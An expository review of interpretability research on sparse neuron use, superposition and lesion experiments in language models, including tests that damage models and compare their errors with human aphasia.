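Suppose a layer has 100 neurons and at most two concepts are active on any token. A local code can store 100 concepts, one per neuron. An overlapping code could store 1,000 by giving each concept a random set of five neurons, so each neuron would take part in about 50 concepts. Two active concepts would use at most ten neurons, and at least 90 would be at zero without being switched off.

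| Damage | Local code, 100 concepts | Overlapping code, 1,000 concepts |
|---|---|---|
| The 90 weakest neurons off, chosen afresh for each token | Nothing lost | Nothing lost |
| One neuron deleted everywhere | One concept lost | About 50 concepts keep four of their five neurons |
| The same 90 random neurons deleted everywhere | 90% of concepts lost | 58% of concepts lose all five neurons |

The local code, which has no superposition, and the overlapping code, which has a great deal, both pass Goodfire's kind of test perfectly. They respond differently only when a neuron stays off. The local code then loses one concept entirely, while the overlapping code represents about a twentieth of its concepts slightly less well.

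The table also shows why a mild result in the first row is weak evidence about the third. Dropping weak activity on one token at a time leaves every neuron available for other tokens, so it doesn't show that the model could permanently lose nine neurons in ten. The test also doesn't yield a smaller model that could run without the dropped neurons, because it can decide which to switch off only after all the neurons in the chosen experts have responded to the token.

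In *Tiny Brains, Giant Impact*, permanently removing close to 10% of neurons at random disabled Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, whereas Qwen3.6-35B-A3B still predicted text well with 92.2% of the neurons in its chosen experts switched off. The models and measures differ, and random removal also hits strongly active neurons. But most of the contrast probably comes from the choice of neurons, because Qwen's neurons remained available for the tokens that needed them and Llama's did not.

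### The same test on 23 models

Goodfire's sparsity figures came from one model. inneratom-ai applied the test to 23 open models with 270 million to 35 billion weights. Six were mixtures of experts and 17 were dense, meaning all their neurons run on every token. For each model, the researchers looked for the smallest share of neurons they could keep while raising loss by no more than 2.9%.

In all four dense families, larger models needed a smaller share of their neurons. In Google's Gemma 3, the share fell from 37.9% in the smallest model to 21.5% in the largest. But the largest has 36 times as many neurons, so it needed about 20 times as many on each token.

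| Family | Sizes (weights) | Neurons kept per token, smallest to largest model | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 | 270 million to 27 billion | 14,000 to 286,000 | 20.5 times |
| Qwen3 | 0.6 to 14 billion | 31,000 to 187,000 | 6.1 times |
| OLMo | 1 to 7 billion | 45,000 to 105,000 | 2.3 times |
| Granite | 2 to 8 billion | 121,000 to 170,000 | 1.4 times |

The rising number of neurons used per token matters most for understanding a model by reading its neurons, because explaining a single prediction of the largest Gemma 3 model could involve 286,000 of them. The falling share of neurons used is at least as important for understanding damage. If each token uses 21.5% of the neurons, as in the largest model, the average neuron is in use on 21.5% of the tokens, because both figures count the same pairs of neurons and tokens. In the smallest Gemma 3 model, the average neuron is in use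 on 37.9% of the tokens.

Deleting one neuron from a larger model should therefore affect fewer predictions, and each of those predictions would still have many more neurons contributing to it. Both are reasons to expect larger models to lose less from a single deletion, but inneratom-ai did not delete any neurons permanently. The figures also don't show how much usage varies between neurons. With an average of 21.5%, some neurons could be in use on almost every token and others on one in a million.

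If each token used a random set of neurons, fewer than 1% of the neurons in the largest Gemma 3 model would still be unused after 20 tokens. Real use is far more clustered, since neurons for chemistry are rarely used in a love letter. Still, a neuron that the test switched off on one word may well have been among the most strongly active a sentence later.

inneratom-ai also questioned how much the router contributes to the apparent selectivity of neurons in a mixture of experts. In two such models, neurons looked unusually selective, meaning that their strongest activity fell on few distinct tokens, but only when measured on the tokens the router had sent them. When inneratom-ai grouped the same tokens with a standard clustering method instead of the router, the neurons looked almost as selective. So in those models, much of the apparent selectivity comes from sorting the tokens beforehand.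 The same may not be true of Goodfire's model, where the choice of expert depends much less on which token it is, and inneratom-ai had not yet checked.

### Two hundred neurons for one choice

A model may need 100,000 neurons to predict a token but only a few hundred to get one aspect of it right. Arora and colleagues looked for the neurons that Llama 3.1 8B uses to make a verb agree with its subject. For example, after "The secretaries near the cars", the model should prefer "have" to "has". They ranked neurons by their estimated effect on this preference in 300 pairs of sentences, then tested the highest-ranked ones on 40 other pairs.

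The test works in two directions. Let m be the model's lead for the correct verb form, measured as a difference between the scores of the two forms. The researchers first kept only the chosen neurons, the circuit, and set all the others to their average values. They called the result faithfulness:

(m with only the circuit − m with every neuron at its average) / (m of the intact model − m with every neuron at its average).

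A value of 1 means that the circuit preserves the whole preference. They then did the opposite, setting the circuit's neurons to their average values and leaving the others unchanged. They call the result of the same formula completeness, and its ideal value is 0, because if the circuit is complete, the other neurons preserve none of the preference. With about 200 neurons in the circuit, both measures were close to ideal.

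Earlier researchers had often found neurons too numerous for this kind of analysis. Arora and colleagues attributed much of the problem to measuring the numbers that an MLP block adds to the residual stream. Measuring the hidden units inside the block instead gave circuits about 100 times smaller. With a better way of estimating each neuron's effect, circuits of neurons became as small as circuits of features from sparse autoencoders. Such small circuits would be surprising if neurons were an arbitrary way of dividing up the model's activity.

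However, the 200 neurons do not produce the sentence on their own. The test sentences follow a few templates, so the average values of the other neurons already contain what the sentences have in common. The circuit mainly has to supply the difference between singular and plural. That explains most of the gap between its 200 neurons and the 105,000 per token that inneratom-ai found in OLMo's 7-billion-weight model, which had to predict ordinary text.

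Arora and colleagues also count the same neuron at two different words as two separate parts of a circuit. A neuron might encode the plural at "secretaries" and do nothing useful at "near", and their method can switch it off at "near" while keeping it at "secretaries". The small groups of neurons that handle grammar can also have other uses in other texts. Permanently deleting a neuron would remove it at both words and in all of those texts.

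The choice of texts limits all of these experiments. In *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability*, testingthewaters (2026) asked which texts Goodfire used and listed kinds that might give different results, including gibberish, patterns that a model has to learn from the prompt, and jailbreaks, which are prompts meant to get around a model's safety training. A neuron that matters only for one of these kinds could be among the weakest on every token of an ordinary test set. Deleting it would then leave the measured loss unchanged but make the model worse on that kind of text.

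## Units whose removal takes away grammar, reasoning or a single language

Arora and colleagues needed about 200 neurons to account for subject-verb agreement in Llama 3.1 8B. An older and much smaller language model depended on only two units for the hardest sentences of this kind. Lakretz, Kruszewski and colleagues (2019), in *The emergence of number and syntax units in LSTM language models*, studied a recurrent network with 1,300 units in two layers. A recurrent network reads a sentence one word at a time and carries information forward in memory. The researchers set each unit to zero in turn and checked whether the model still rated the correct verb form as more likely than the incorrect one. Guessing would be right half the time.

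| Sentence | Intact | Unit 776 removed | Unit 988 removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| The boys near the car greet | 92.0% | 48.0% | Little change |
| The boy near the cars greets | 87.2% | Little change | 54.2% |
| The boys near the car kindly greet | 99.2% | 63.7% | Little change |
| The boy near the cars kindly greets | 91.2% | Little change | 54.0% |
| The boy greets | 100% | Little change | Little change |

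Removing unit 776 impairs verb agreement only with plural subjects, and removing unit 988 impairs it only with singular ones, so the two lesions produce a double dissociation. But neither lesion makes much difference when the verb closely follows the subject, because other units also encode the number of the latest noun, in a more distributed way. This back-up is weaker over a longer gap. In "The boy openly and deliberately greets", removing unit 988 lowers accuracy from 98.7% to 82%, although no other noun intervenes. The back-up fails when a noun of the other number comes between the subject and the verb. Units 776 and 988 still carry the right number in that case because new nouns have little effect on them once they have stored the subject's number.

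On sentences from real text, removing the plural unit lowered accuracy from 93.9% to 75.3%, but removing the singular unit had no comparable effect. Testing only on these sentences would not have revealed the singular unit's role.

### Language neurons and physics neurons

*Modular Cognitive Architecture Emerges in Large Language Models* looks for the loss of much broader abilities. Pengrui Han and three colleagues at MIT assembled 46 tasks of four kinds: language, formal reasoning (arithmetic, logic and code), reasoning about the physical world, and reasoning about other people. In humans, each kind draws on a different brain network. The team tested six open models with 24 to 123 billion weights.

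Each task consisted of pairs of problems that differ slightly but have different answers. In a language task, "the actresses" requires "stand" and "the actress" requires "stands". In a physics task, a torch pointed at charcoal requires "absorbs" and one pointed at a steel blade requires "reflects". For each task, Han and colleagues gave every neuron the score

(activity on the original problem − activity on the altered problem) × g,

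where g is the rate at which the model's preference for the right answer changes with the neuron's activity. A neuron scores highly only if it responds to the difference between the two problems and also influences the answer. They took the top 0.1% of neurons for each task, which came to between 1,311 and 2,523 neurons depending on the model.

They then disabled one task's neurons and tested the model on each of the other tasks. The table gives the average loss of accuracy in percentage points.

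| Neurons chosen for | Loss on other tasks of the same kind | Loss on tasks of other kinds |
|---|---|---|
| Language | 20.4 | 0.5 |
| Formal reasoning | 32.0 | 3.0 |
| Physical reasoning | 16.0 | 4.1 |
| Social reasoning | 7.9 | 2.0 |

Conversely, disabling the neurons for the three kinds of reasoning lowered scores on the language tasks by only 0.4 points on average. The evidence is weakest for social reasoning, where the differences were not statistically significant.

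These losses are larger than they would be if the neurons were missing. Han and colleagues replaced each neuron's activity with its value on the altered problem, which supplies evidence for the wrong answer. Li and Janson call this kind of harm spoofing. Han and colleagues also tried setting the neurons to zero in one of the models, Qwen2.5-32B, and the losses were smaller. Zeroing the language neurons lowered scores on language tasks by 8.5 points instead of 19.6, and zeroing the physics neurons lowered scores on physics tasks by 3.7 points instead of 14.9.

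Zeroing also tests neurons that the replacement method can miss. Replacement values from the altered problem leave a neuron unchanged if it is equally active on both versions, so that method could miss a language neuron that the model needs just to read a physics question. Zeroing the language neurons lowered scores on the other kinds of task by only 0.7 points, so the separation was not an artefact of the replacement values.

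The control for these lesions was to remove neurons chosen for other kinds of task, rather than random neurons. This comparison is demanding because the control neurons are equally numerous and are known to matter for something. Han and colleagues also applied their search to GPT-2-small, which can do most of the language tasks but fails the reasoning ones. Its neurons separated language from everything else but barely distinguished the three kinds of reasoning. If the wording of the tasks had created the groups, the same groups should have appeared in GPT-2-small.

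To see how such damage affects ordinary writing, they asked Qwen2.5-32B how two identical rubber bands would differ when stretched and released if one had spent several days in a hot car. With the top 5% of language neurons set to zero, the model correctly answered that the heated band would pull back more weakly and return less fully to its original length, but it made grammatical errors and wrote non-words such as "entangment". With the top 5% of physics neurons set to zero, it wrote grammatical sentences but claimed that the heated band would return more closely to its original length.

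That is one answer to one question, from a lesion fifty times as large as those in the table. In tests on the same model, disabling 5% of neurons lowered accuracy by 43.0 points on tasks of the same kind and by 16.6 points on tasks of other kinds. Damage of that size is still selective on average, but it extends well beyond one ability. A double dissociation also doesn't require separate modules, as Plaut and Shallice showed with their reading network.

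### Groups of six to nine neurons

Shilov, Fel and colleagues (2026), in *Large-scale Neuron Community Discovery Reveals Neuron-Sparse Behaviors in Language Models*, grouped neurons using the model's activity, whereas Han and colleagues began with tasks that people had defined. They ran Llama-3.1-8B on about ten million pieces of text and recorded the five neurons in each layer that most influenced the next token. They linked neurons that appeared together more often than chance would predict, then used a standard method to divide the resulting network of links into communities.

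To qualify, a community of neurons had to pass two tests on new text. Switching off its neurons had to change the model's predictions substantially, and keeping them while switching off nearly all the other MLP neurons in the same layers had to leave the predictions almost unchanged. Shilov and colleagues measured the change with the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is 0 for identical predictions. Their threshold for a substantial change was about 0.7, which is the divergence when a model is certain of a token and damage halves that token's probability.

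| What the community does | Neurons | Text so far | Intact prediction | Prediction without the community |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chooses a word that can follow "an" | 6 | Diagnostic services play an | essential (75%) | crucial (33%) |
| Chooses "is" or "are" after "there" | 9 | Ten cards are put into five envelopes so that there | are (100%) | is (65%) |
| Detects plural -s | 9 | Finally, some NGOs | are (13%) | leaders (53%) |
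| Copies a name from earlier in the text | 7 | A passage about malware disguised as Delta.exe, ending "should check the" | Delta (100%) | location (85%) |

Without the plural community, the model continues as if "NGOs" were "NGO". The 1986 account of distributed networks would not predict this kind of loss, since the community's nine neurons are about 0.002% of the model's total.

The group for "an" shows how such neurons work together. Shilov and colleagues switched off all the other MLP neurons in the group's six layers, except for four that matter on a large share of all text. They then tested every subset of the group's six neurons.

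| Members kept | Average divergence from the intact prediction |
|---|---|
| All six | 0.06 |
| Any five | 0.06 to 0.07 |
| All except the neurons in layers 5 and 14 | 0.65 |
| All except the neurons in layers 5, 12 and 14 | 2.20 |
| Only the neuron in layer 14 | 0.68 |
| Only the neurons in layers 5 and 14 | 0.07 |
| None | 4.56 |

Two of the six neurons are enough, and no single one is necessary. The neuron in layer 14 produces most of the effect when it is alone, but the others can replace it. Anyone who removed the six one at a time would therefore conclude that none of them mattered, as in the example with two redundant nodes. Shilov and colleagues call this redundant voting.

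In the copying community, by contrast, removing one neuron in layer 23 raises the divergence from 0.05 to 7.37, the value that would result if a token's probability fell from 1 to about 1 in 1,600. Shilov and colleagues highlight a pair of neurons in the model's first two layers for plural -s, and a single neuron in layer 19 for "is" and "are". Small skills in the same model can therefore differ in whether they survive the loss of a single neuron.

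Most of the model's work could not be traced to small groups of neurons in this way. Communities of up to 128 neurons accounted for the contribution of at least one layer on 10.3% of the texts, compared with about 3% for communities with shuffled members. Only 3.3% of the texts had a community that accounted for twelve or more layers. Of the communities that Shilov and colleagues classified, about 42% complete common phrases such as "each other", and fewer than 4% retrieve or calculate something. The search examined only the last position in each text, so it may have missed other communities, especially any whose neurons act at several different words. The lesions were also limited to that position, whereas permanently removing the plural neurons would affect how the model processes every earlier word too.

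### Removing one language

A multilingual model could use the same neurons for every language or reserve some for each one. In *Computational Lesions in Multilingual Language Models Separate Shared and Language-specific Brain Alignment*, Cui, Sun and colleagues (2026) tested this by removing individual weights, rather than neurons, from six models with roughly 7 to 14 billion weights. After training each model further on English, Chinese and French, they identified a shared core of weights important for all three languages and other groups of weights especially important for one. They then set the top 1% of each group to zero.

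Damage to the core caused general collapse. The perplexity of Qwen2.5-7B on an English test rose from 6.75 to about 3.8 million. A model that gave equal probability to each of Qwen's roughly 150,000 tokens would score about 150,000, so the damaged model was confidently predicting wrong tokens.

Damage to the weights for a single language left the models working. To test whether its effect was selective, Cui and colleagues measured how well each model's internal activity predicted brain scans of 112 people who had listened to *The Little Prince* in their native English, Chinese or French. Damage to the core reduced the correlation between predicted and actual brain activity by an average of 60%. Damage to the weights for one language had a smaller effect, which was largest for native speakers of that language. Damage to the English or French weights also affected predictions for speakers of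 the other language more than for Chinese speakers, so the separation between languages was only partial.

Predicting brain activity is an indirect measure of language ability, and a model could get worse at either one alone. Cui and colleagues also acknowledge that a model with a damaged core may predict brain activity badly simply because it has stopped working. They included random lesions as a control, but say that these do not fully rule out this explanation.

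*Distribution-aware Language Neuron Identification in Multilingual Large Language Models* provides more direct evidence because it measured damage to the languages themselves. In Llama-3.1-8B, the researchers shifted each language's selected neurons to their average activity on other languages. On average, this did more than 200 times as much damage to the target language as to the others. The harm to other languages was smaller than the slight harm from shifting random neurons. Researchers have removed single languages from language models more cleanly than any other broad ability they have tried to remove.

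### Lesions with little or no selective effect

Other searches in 2026 found neurons that seemed to serve a particular function but whose removal had little effect. For *A Study of Crosslinguistic Influence in Language Models*, Issam, Semerci and colleagues (2026) trained small bilingual models, each on one of 15 first languages and then on English as well. They identified the 5% of attention and MLP units in each layer that seemed most important for English grammar, about 3,200 units in all. Setting these to zero lowered accuracy on a grammar test by up to 3 percentage points, compared with less than 1 point for random units. An English-only model of the same type scored about 77%, where guessing gives 50%, so a 3-point drop is roughly a ninth of such a model's margin over guessing.

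When Issam and colleagues instead targeted units in the residual stream, the output of whole layers, the damage was virtually indistinguishable from that of removing units at random. That would be expected if, as Linsefors proposes, the residual stream compresses features and the MLP neurons do not.

However, the null result depended on the test. When each English sentence followed its translation into the model's first language, removing the targeted units of the residual stream lowered accuracy by nearly 5 points, more than removing the attention and MLP units did. This time, the search had identified units in the last layers. Issam and colleagues suggest that later layers normally repair the damage, and that a lesion near the end leaves no layers to do so.

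Griffiths and Musolesi (2026), in *Emergent Semantic Role Understanding in Language Models*, looked for neurons that track who did what to whom. In "The dog took a long walk in the park", for example, the dog is the agent and the park is the location. They trained four small models and found neurons that seemed selective for agents, times, locations or manners. They set those neurons' weights to zero, trained the models to answer questions about such roles, and scored the answers by their overlap with the correct words. They also tested the GPT-2 and Pythia model families, but did not train those models further after zeroing the weights.

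| Model (weights) | Change in score on agents, agent neurons removed | Change in score on times, time neurons removed |
|---|---|---|
| Own model, 0.4 million | −2.9 | −2.4 |
| Own model, 3.2 million | −1.9 | −4.9 |
| Own model, 18.9 million | +1.9 | −2.4 |
| Own model, 56.7 million | +14.4 | −4.9 |
| GPT-2, 124 million | −9.4 | −0.5 |
| GPT-2, 355 million | −0.8 | −3.9 |
| Pythia, 70 million | −8.3 | not given |
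| Pythia, 160 million | −1.5 | not given |
| Pythia, 410 million | +0.5 | −1.2 |

In all three families, removing agent neurons harmed the smallest model but made little difference to the largest, or even helped it. Griffiths and Musolesi conclude that larger models spread this information more widely and that some of their agent neurons interfere with the task. The evidence for interference is weaker, because the 14.4-point gain comes from a single training run. In repeated tests on GPT-2 and Pythia, the harm from removal shrank to about zero but did not become a gain.

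The search may explain part of the fading, because it selected at most 20 neurons per layer regardless of model size. That is about 4% of each MLP layer in the smallest of their own models but 0.7% in the largest. This explanation is weaker for GPT-2, where the larger model's layers are only a third wider.

Removing location and manner neurons had almost no effect, except for small gains on manner. But the intact models scored less than 4 out of 100 on each role, so their scores had little room to fall. These results therefore don't show whether the models have specialised neurons for either role.

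Griffiths and Musolesi found that models depended less on a few neurons as they grew to 410 million weights, while Shilov and colleagues found skills that depend on six to nine neurons in a model with 8 billion. These findings are in tension, but the skills are very different. Choosing a word that can follow "an" is a frequent decision with a clear right answer, whereas working out who did something can depend on the whole sentence. Shilov and colleagues speculate, but have not tested, that training dedicates small groups of neurons to frequent operations that require precision, to keep other activity from interfering with them.

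### How much selectivity comes from the search

Removing the neurons most important to a task can damage other abilities too. In *Exploring the Limits of Pruning* (2026), removing the neurons most selective for a task brought models close to failure at about 5% removal and to complete collapse near 10%, by which point they produced incoherent or meaningless text. The removed neurons evidently did much more than the one task, or other neurons could not function without them.

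Some searches make a selective result more likely by discarding whatever tasks have in common. *Identifying Good and Bad Neurons for Task-Level Controllable LLMs* (2026) reports that the neurons chosen for a task mainly affected that task once the researchers had excluded neurons relevant to several tasks. Han and colleagues' method has a milder form of this bias. A neuron with an activity of 5 on both problems in a pair scores (5 − 5) × g = 0, even if the model can't function without it.

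The search method may also help explain why studies of the same kind of component disagree. Li and Subramani found that, with one method, removing the attention heads and MLP blocks chosen for a task harmed that task hardly more than removing those chosen for another task. But in *Compressed Sensing for Capability Localization in Large Language Models* (2026), setting five attention heads to zero in Llama-3.1-8B lowered performance by 40.6% on mathematical word problems and 60.2% on arithmetic, compared with 1.0% on general tasks. Removing five random heads lowered performance on the word problems by about 6% and had no clear effect on arithmetic.

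Even without any of these steps, picking the neurons most important to one ability creates some selectivity. Suppose every neuron in a model supports two abilities, A and B. Its contributions to each are drawn independently from an exponential distribution, which has many small values and a few large ones, so the model has no separate parts for the two abilities. Removing the share f of neurons that contribute most to A then removes f of the support for B and 1 + ln(1/f) times as much of the support for A.

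| Share of neurons removed | Ratio of losses in the example | Ratio in Qwen2.5-32B, same kind of task to other kinds |
|---|---|---|
| 0.05% | 8.6 | 12.9 |
| 0.1% | 7.9 | 9.0 |
| 1% | 5.6 | 4.7 |
| 5% | 4.0 | 2.6 |

The numbers are only roughly comparable, because the example measures lost support and the experiment measures lost accuracy. Still, a model without modules could produce a ratio of about nine to one, and the ratio would shrink as the lesion grew, as it did in Qwen. Han and colleagues' better evidence is that neurons selected using one language task also mattered for other language tasks, and much less for physics. They searched one task at a time and never compared the four kinds of task, so the search alone could not have created that pattern.

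The ratio for single languages, more than 200, is far higher than those in the example. A search for language neurons presumably excludes neurons that all languages use, which would explain why the model keeps its other languages but not why it gets so much worse at the target language. Shilov and colleagues' communities are even harder to attribute to the choice of task, because their search didn't use tasks. Yet of the 20,339 texts on which the full community for "an" passed their tests, 99.7% ended in the word "an".

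## Damaged language models given tests for aphasia

When Han and colleagues switched off a model's language neurons, it still understood a question about rubber bands but answered with grammatical errors and non-words. People can have similar trouble with aphasia, a loss of language after brain damage, most often a stroke. In Broca's aphasia, speech is slow and ungrammatical, but the person usually understands others fairly well. In Wernicke's aphasia, speech is fluent but makes little sense. Researchers use lesion-symptom mapping to learn which brain regions each part of language depends on. They compare the location of the damage in many patients with the errors those patients make.

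In 2026, several groups damaged language models and gave them versions of clinical tests for aphasia. The models made many of the same kinds of error as patients. Researchers disagree about whether this is evidence that models and brains organise language similarly, or whether broad labels such as "semantic error" cover different kinds of failure.

### One weight matrix at a time

Roll, Kries and colleagues (2026) give the most detailed record of symptoms in *Artificial Aphasias in Lesioned Language Models*. They damaged five models from the Llama, Gemma and OLMo families, each with about one billion weights. Every layer of these models has seven main weight matrices, four in the attention heads and three in the MLP block. In the attention heads, the query and key matrices determine which earlier tokens a token reads from, and the value and output matrices determine what it takes from them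 and writes to the residual stream. In the MLP block, the gate and up matrices set the activity of the hidden units, and the down matrix writes the result to the residual stream.

Each lesion set about 25%, 50%, 75% or all of the weights in one matrix of one layer to zero. The damaged model then responded to 20 prompts from a written aphasia test. For example, it had to describe its first job, repeat the word "catastrophe", and say whether people cut grass with an axe. Another language model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, checked each of the 112,426 responses for 21 symptoms.

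At least one symptom appeared in 56.8% of responses after attention damage and in 59.4% after MLP damage. The mix of symptoms differed more clearly. According to Roll and colleagues, MLP damage shifted responses towards vague content, stock phrases and off-topic remarks, while attention damage had relatively more effect on fluency and word forms.

This difference in kind is reliable but small. Over all 21 symptoms, it was about as large as the effect of raising the severity of a lesion by one step. A classifier given the symptoms from a single lesion distinguished attention damage from MLP damage 55% to 57% of the time, where guessing gives 50%. Of the eight largest differences in single symptoms, only two remained clear after correction for multiple tests: unclear meaning was 2.7 percentage points more common after MLP damage, and false starts were 1.0 point more common. False starts are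 a fluency symptom, so that result doesn't fit the claim that attention damage is worse for fluency.

Some of the similarities between the effects of lesioning different matrices follow from arithmetic. Each hidden unit in these models multiplies a number from the gate matrix by a number from the up matrix, so setting either entire matrix to zero makes the whole MLP block output zero. Setting the down matrix to zero does the same. In the attention heads, zeroing the entire query or key matrix makes each token attend equally to all the tokens available to it, and zeroing the value or output matrix makes the heads output zero. Roll and colleagues report that query and key lesions had similar effects, as did value and output lesions. Complete lesions to either matrix in a pair must have the same effect, so only partial lesions can show whether the two matrices differ.

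The effect of a lesion depended on its layer. Asked to describe a scene in which a boy pushes a girl, Gemma repeated the word "the" when the gate matrix in its first layer was set to zero. When the up matrix in layer 8 was set to zero instead, it wrote "She has a thing. The boy has a thing." Zeroing either matrix silences its MLP block, so the difference comes from the block's position.

Across the models, lesions in the earliest layers did the most harm. Missing word endings and function words (such as "the" and "of") were most common after damage to the first layers, and several symptoms of lost meaning peaked in the first half of the model. Malformed words and false starts peaked about 60% of the way through, though the peak for malformed words rests on few cases, because the average phonological symptom appeared in only 0.2% of responses. Lesions more than about 70% of the way through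 had almost no effect. Roll and colleagues speculate that models process grammar and meaning early so that later layers can be used mainly to produce the text.

### Symptoms in undamaged models

Undamaged models also show symptoms, so the 56.8% and 59.4% figures don't measure the effect of damage alone. Roll and colleagues compared damaged models, undamaged models and people with aphasia on tasks that call for connected text, such as telling a story. The table gives the average rate of symptoms in each group.

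| Symptoms | People with aphasia | Damaged models | Undamaged models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Meaning | 18.3% | 4.3% | 4.4% |
| Grammar | 17.7% | 1.3% | 1.1% |
| Fluency | 15.0% | 1.3% | 0.0% |
| Word forms | 4.6% | 0.1% | 0.0% |
| Repetition loops, stock phrases, off-topic replies | 14.2% | 33.4% | 32.3% |

On average, the damage raised the rate of the most common group of symptoms by about one percentage point, so most of the loops and off-topic replies were there before the damage. That average includes mild lesions and lesions in late layers, so it understates the effect that severe damage to early layers can have. The models always chose the most probable next token, with no penalty for repetition, which makes loops more likely. In a smaller test with some randomness and a repetition penalty, Gemma produced no loops even after damage to its gate matrices.

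The same problem affects the comparison between types of model. Models with instruction tuning, which is extra training to follow requests, had 81% fewer symptoms than models without it. At least part of this gap is probably a difference in ordinary behaviour, because a model without such tuning has only learned to continue text and may follow a test question with more questions or repeat itself even when intact. Tuning could also make a model more tolerant of damage. The mix of symptoms across lesions was similar with and without tuning (an average correlation of 0.857), so tuning seems to have changed how often the symptoms appeared more than which matrices produced them when damaged.

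### Larger models need heavier damage

The five small models have 16 or 26 layers, and damaging one matrix in one layer was often enough to change their responses. At seven billion weights, removing a component from a single layer produced no detectable symptoms, and removing pairs of components did very little, so Roll and colleagues had to damage several layers at once. Setting 25% of the gate weights in those layers to zero caused repetition loops in 41% of responses, while the same damage to the key matrices caused them in 2%.

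Larger models usually have more layers, so each matrix is a smaller part of the model and the other layers have more opportunity to make up for damage to it. Griffiths and Musolesi similarly found that removing agent neurons did less harm in larger models. The evidence from the 7-billion-weight model is weaker because Roll and colleagues ran only a few targeted tests on it instead of repeating the full study.

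The University of South Carolina group found that a larger model, with 13 billion weights, could still fail after damage to one layer if the damage added false signals.

### From a model's errors to a patient's brain

Fridriksson, Newman-Norlund and colleagues (2026), in *Stroke Lesions as a Rosetta Stone for Language Model Interpretability*, introduced the Brain-LLM Unified Model (BLUM), a framework that uses stroke patients as a standard for judging what a lesion does to a language model. The group has a database of 410 patients with aphasia, but not all had usable records of their errors and brain damage, so the analysis covered 214 for picture naming and 184 for sentence completion.

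The researchers first fitted a regression for each of 24 brain regions, using the mix of errors a patient made to predict how much of that region the patient had lost. The best regression explained 26% of the variation between patients. They then damaged LLaVA-1.6, a model that processes text and images, by adding random noise to the weights in one of its 40 layers. They gave it the same tests and sorted its answers into the same categories, such as semantic errors ("goat" for a sheep) and word-form errors ("sheeb").

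For each kind and amount of damage, the researchers used the regressions to predict a brain lesion from the model's errors. They also found the five patients whose errors were most like the model's and averaged their real lesions. In 1,333 of 1,987 cases (67.1%) for picture naming and 1,522 of 2,228 (68.3%) for sentence completion, the prediction matched this average better than it matched the average lesion of five random patients. If choosing similar patients made no difference, this would happen in about half of cases.

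Choosing similar patients raised the correlation between predicted and real lesions only slightly, by an average of 0.013 for picture naming and 0.071 for sentence completion. The median gain for naming was 0.073, so in a minority of cases similar patients must have matched much worse than random ones. Before the comparison, the researchers removed cases in which the model made almost no errors, gave almost no answers, or made nearly all its errors in one category.

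The test has a more basic problem. The regressions and the search for five similar patients both predict a lesion from the same list of errors, using the same patients' data, so they should tend to agree on any list within the patients' range, wherever it came from. Suppose someone makes up a list with 50% correct answers, 30% semantic errors and 20% silence. The regressions would predict roughly the damage of patients who make such errors, and the search would pick out those same patients. Fridriksson and colleagues write that the agreement is "not guaranteed by the method", but to show this they would need to run invented error lists through the same procedure. Comparing similar patients with random ones shows that errors carry information about lesions in people, which the regressions had already shown.

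The analysis also linked the model's semantic errors to damage along a lower route through the brain and its word-form errors to damage along an upper route, as in patients. Fridriksson and colleagues acknowledge that this pattern may come from the patients whose data trained the regressions. Some of the researchers hold patents or ownership interests connected with BLUM.

The journal *Patterns* published one of the group's papers in 2026, almost certainly the BLUM study. Europa Press' *Así estudian los científicos el lenguaje de la IA* (2026) names Julius Fridriksson as the paper's lead author. He led the BLUM preprint, released in February, while Yong Yang led the group's other study, on picture naming.

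### Imitating individual patients

In *Lesioned Multimodal Language Models Reproduce Aphasic Picture-Naming Patterns*, Yang, Guan and colleagues (2026) tried to reproduce the errors of 278 individual patients. They used LLaVA-1.6 again, with 158 pictures that it could name correctly before damage. They used noise to disturb a layer's weights for a share of the residual-stream dimensions, and varied the layer, the share and the noise level. They tested each of the 4,000 resulting settings with 50 random draws.

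The damaged model called peas "corn", a pen "pencil" and a tractor "sassd". As the damage increased, the share of correct answers fell from 96.5% to 0.6%. Whether the model degraded gracefully depended heavily on where the damage was. With damage to the last ten layers, it declined gradually, first making semantic errors and then producing non-words. With damage to the first ten layers, it collapsed much sooner, producing non-words or no usable answer. Averaged over all amounts of damage, the model named 20.2% of pictures correctly after damage to its first layer and 71.9% after damage to its last.

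The BLUM preprint reports the opposite for early layers. It describes the first five as fairly robust and suggests early layers as candidates for pruning. Both studies used the same model and the same kind of noise, but they may have covered different amounts of damage. Roll and colleagues' results agree with the picture-naming study, so anyone who wants to remove early layers should probably test them again first.

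The noise also explains how damage to one layer could disable a 13-billion-weight model when removing one component from a layer of a smaller model had no visible effect. Yang and colleagues replaced each affected weight w with

w × (1 + ε),

where ε is a random number with an average of zero and a standard deviation between 1.1 and 2.0. The typical error was therefore larger than the weight itself. Between 18% and 31% of the affected weights changed sign, and their typical size grew by a factor of 1.5 to 2.2. A layer with such weights adds strong false signals to the residual stream, which is the kind of harm that Li and Janson call spoofing. A layer with weights at zero only stops contributing. The noise also affected all the matrices in the layer together, while each of Roll and colleagues' main lesions affected one.

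For 97.8% of patients, Yang and colleagues found a setting at which the model's errors matched the patient's in at least six of seven categories. A match had to fall within the variation that patients show when they take the test twice. But each patient's result is the best of 200,000 runs. In a fairer comparison, the researchers drew five settings at random for each patient, and 34.9% of patients had a match. They also made artificial error lists by drawing the number of errors in each category separately, which removes any relationship between categories. With five of these lists, 25.8% of patients had a match.

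The real settings were therefore better than the artificial lists, by nine percentage points. The 97.8% mostly reflects the size of the search. If all patients were equally easy to match, a rate of 25.8% with five artificial lists would mean that each list had a 5.8% chance of matching. With 100 lists, the chance of at least one match would be

1 − (1 − 0.058)¹⁰⁰ ≈ 99.7%.

Some patients are harder to match than others, so the real rate would rise more slowly, but a search through thousands of settings would still find many matches by luck.

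Yang and colleagues also tried confining the noise to units that had responded most during picture naming, but this changed the share of patients with a good match by only about one percentage point. The errors seem to have depended more on the layer and the amount of noise than on which units the noise affected.

### Broca and Wernicke lesions in a mixture of experts

In *Component-Level Lesioning of Language Models Reveals Clinically Aligned Aphasia Phenotypes* (Wang, Zheng and colleagues, 2026), a University of Manchester team and its collaborators used patients' speech to choose which model components to damage. They compared OLMoE, a mixture-of-experts model, with OLMo, a related dense model. OLMoE has 64 experts in each of its 16 layers and uses eight per layer for each token.

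The researchers trained copies of each model on transcripts from people with Broca's or Wernicke's aphasia, and recorded which parts of the model the training affected most. The parts were whole experts in OLMoE and hidden dimensions of MLP blocks in OLMo. The researchers then damaged the most affected parts in the original models, up to 2% of the total, or about 20 experts in OLMoE. In the main test, they overwrote the weights of these parts with random numbers.

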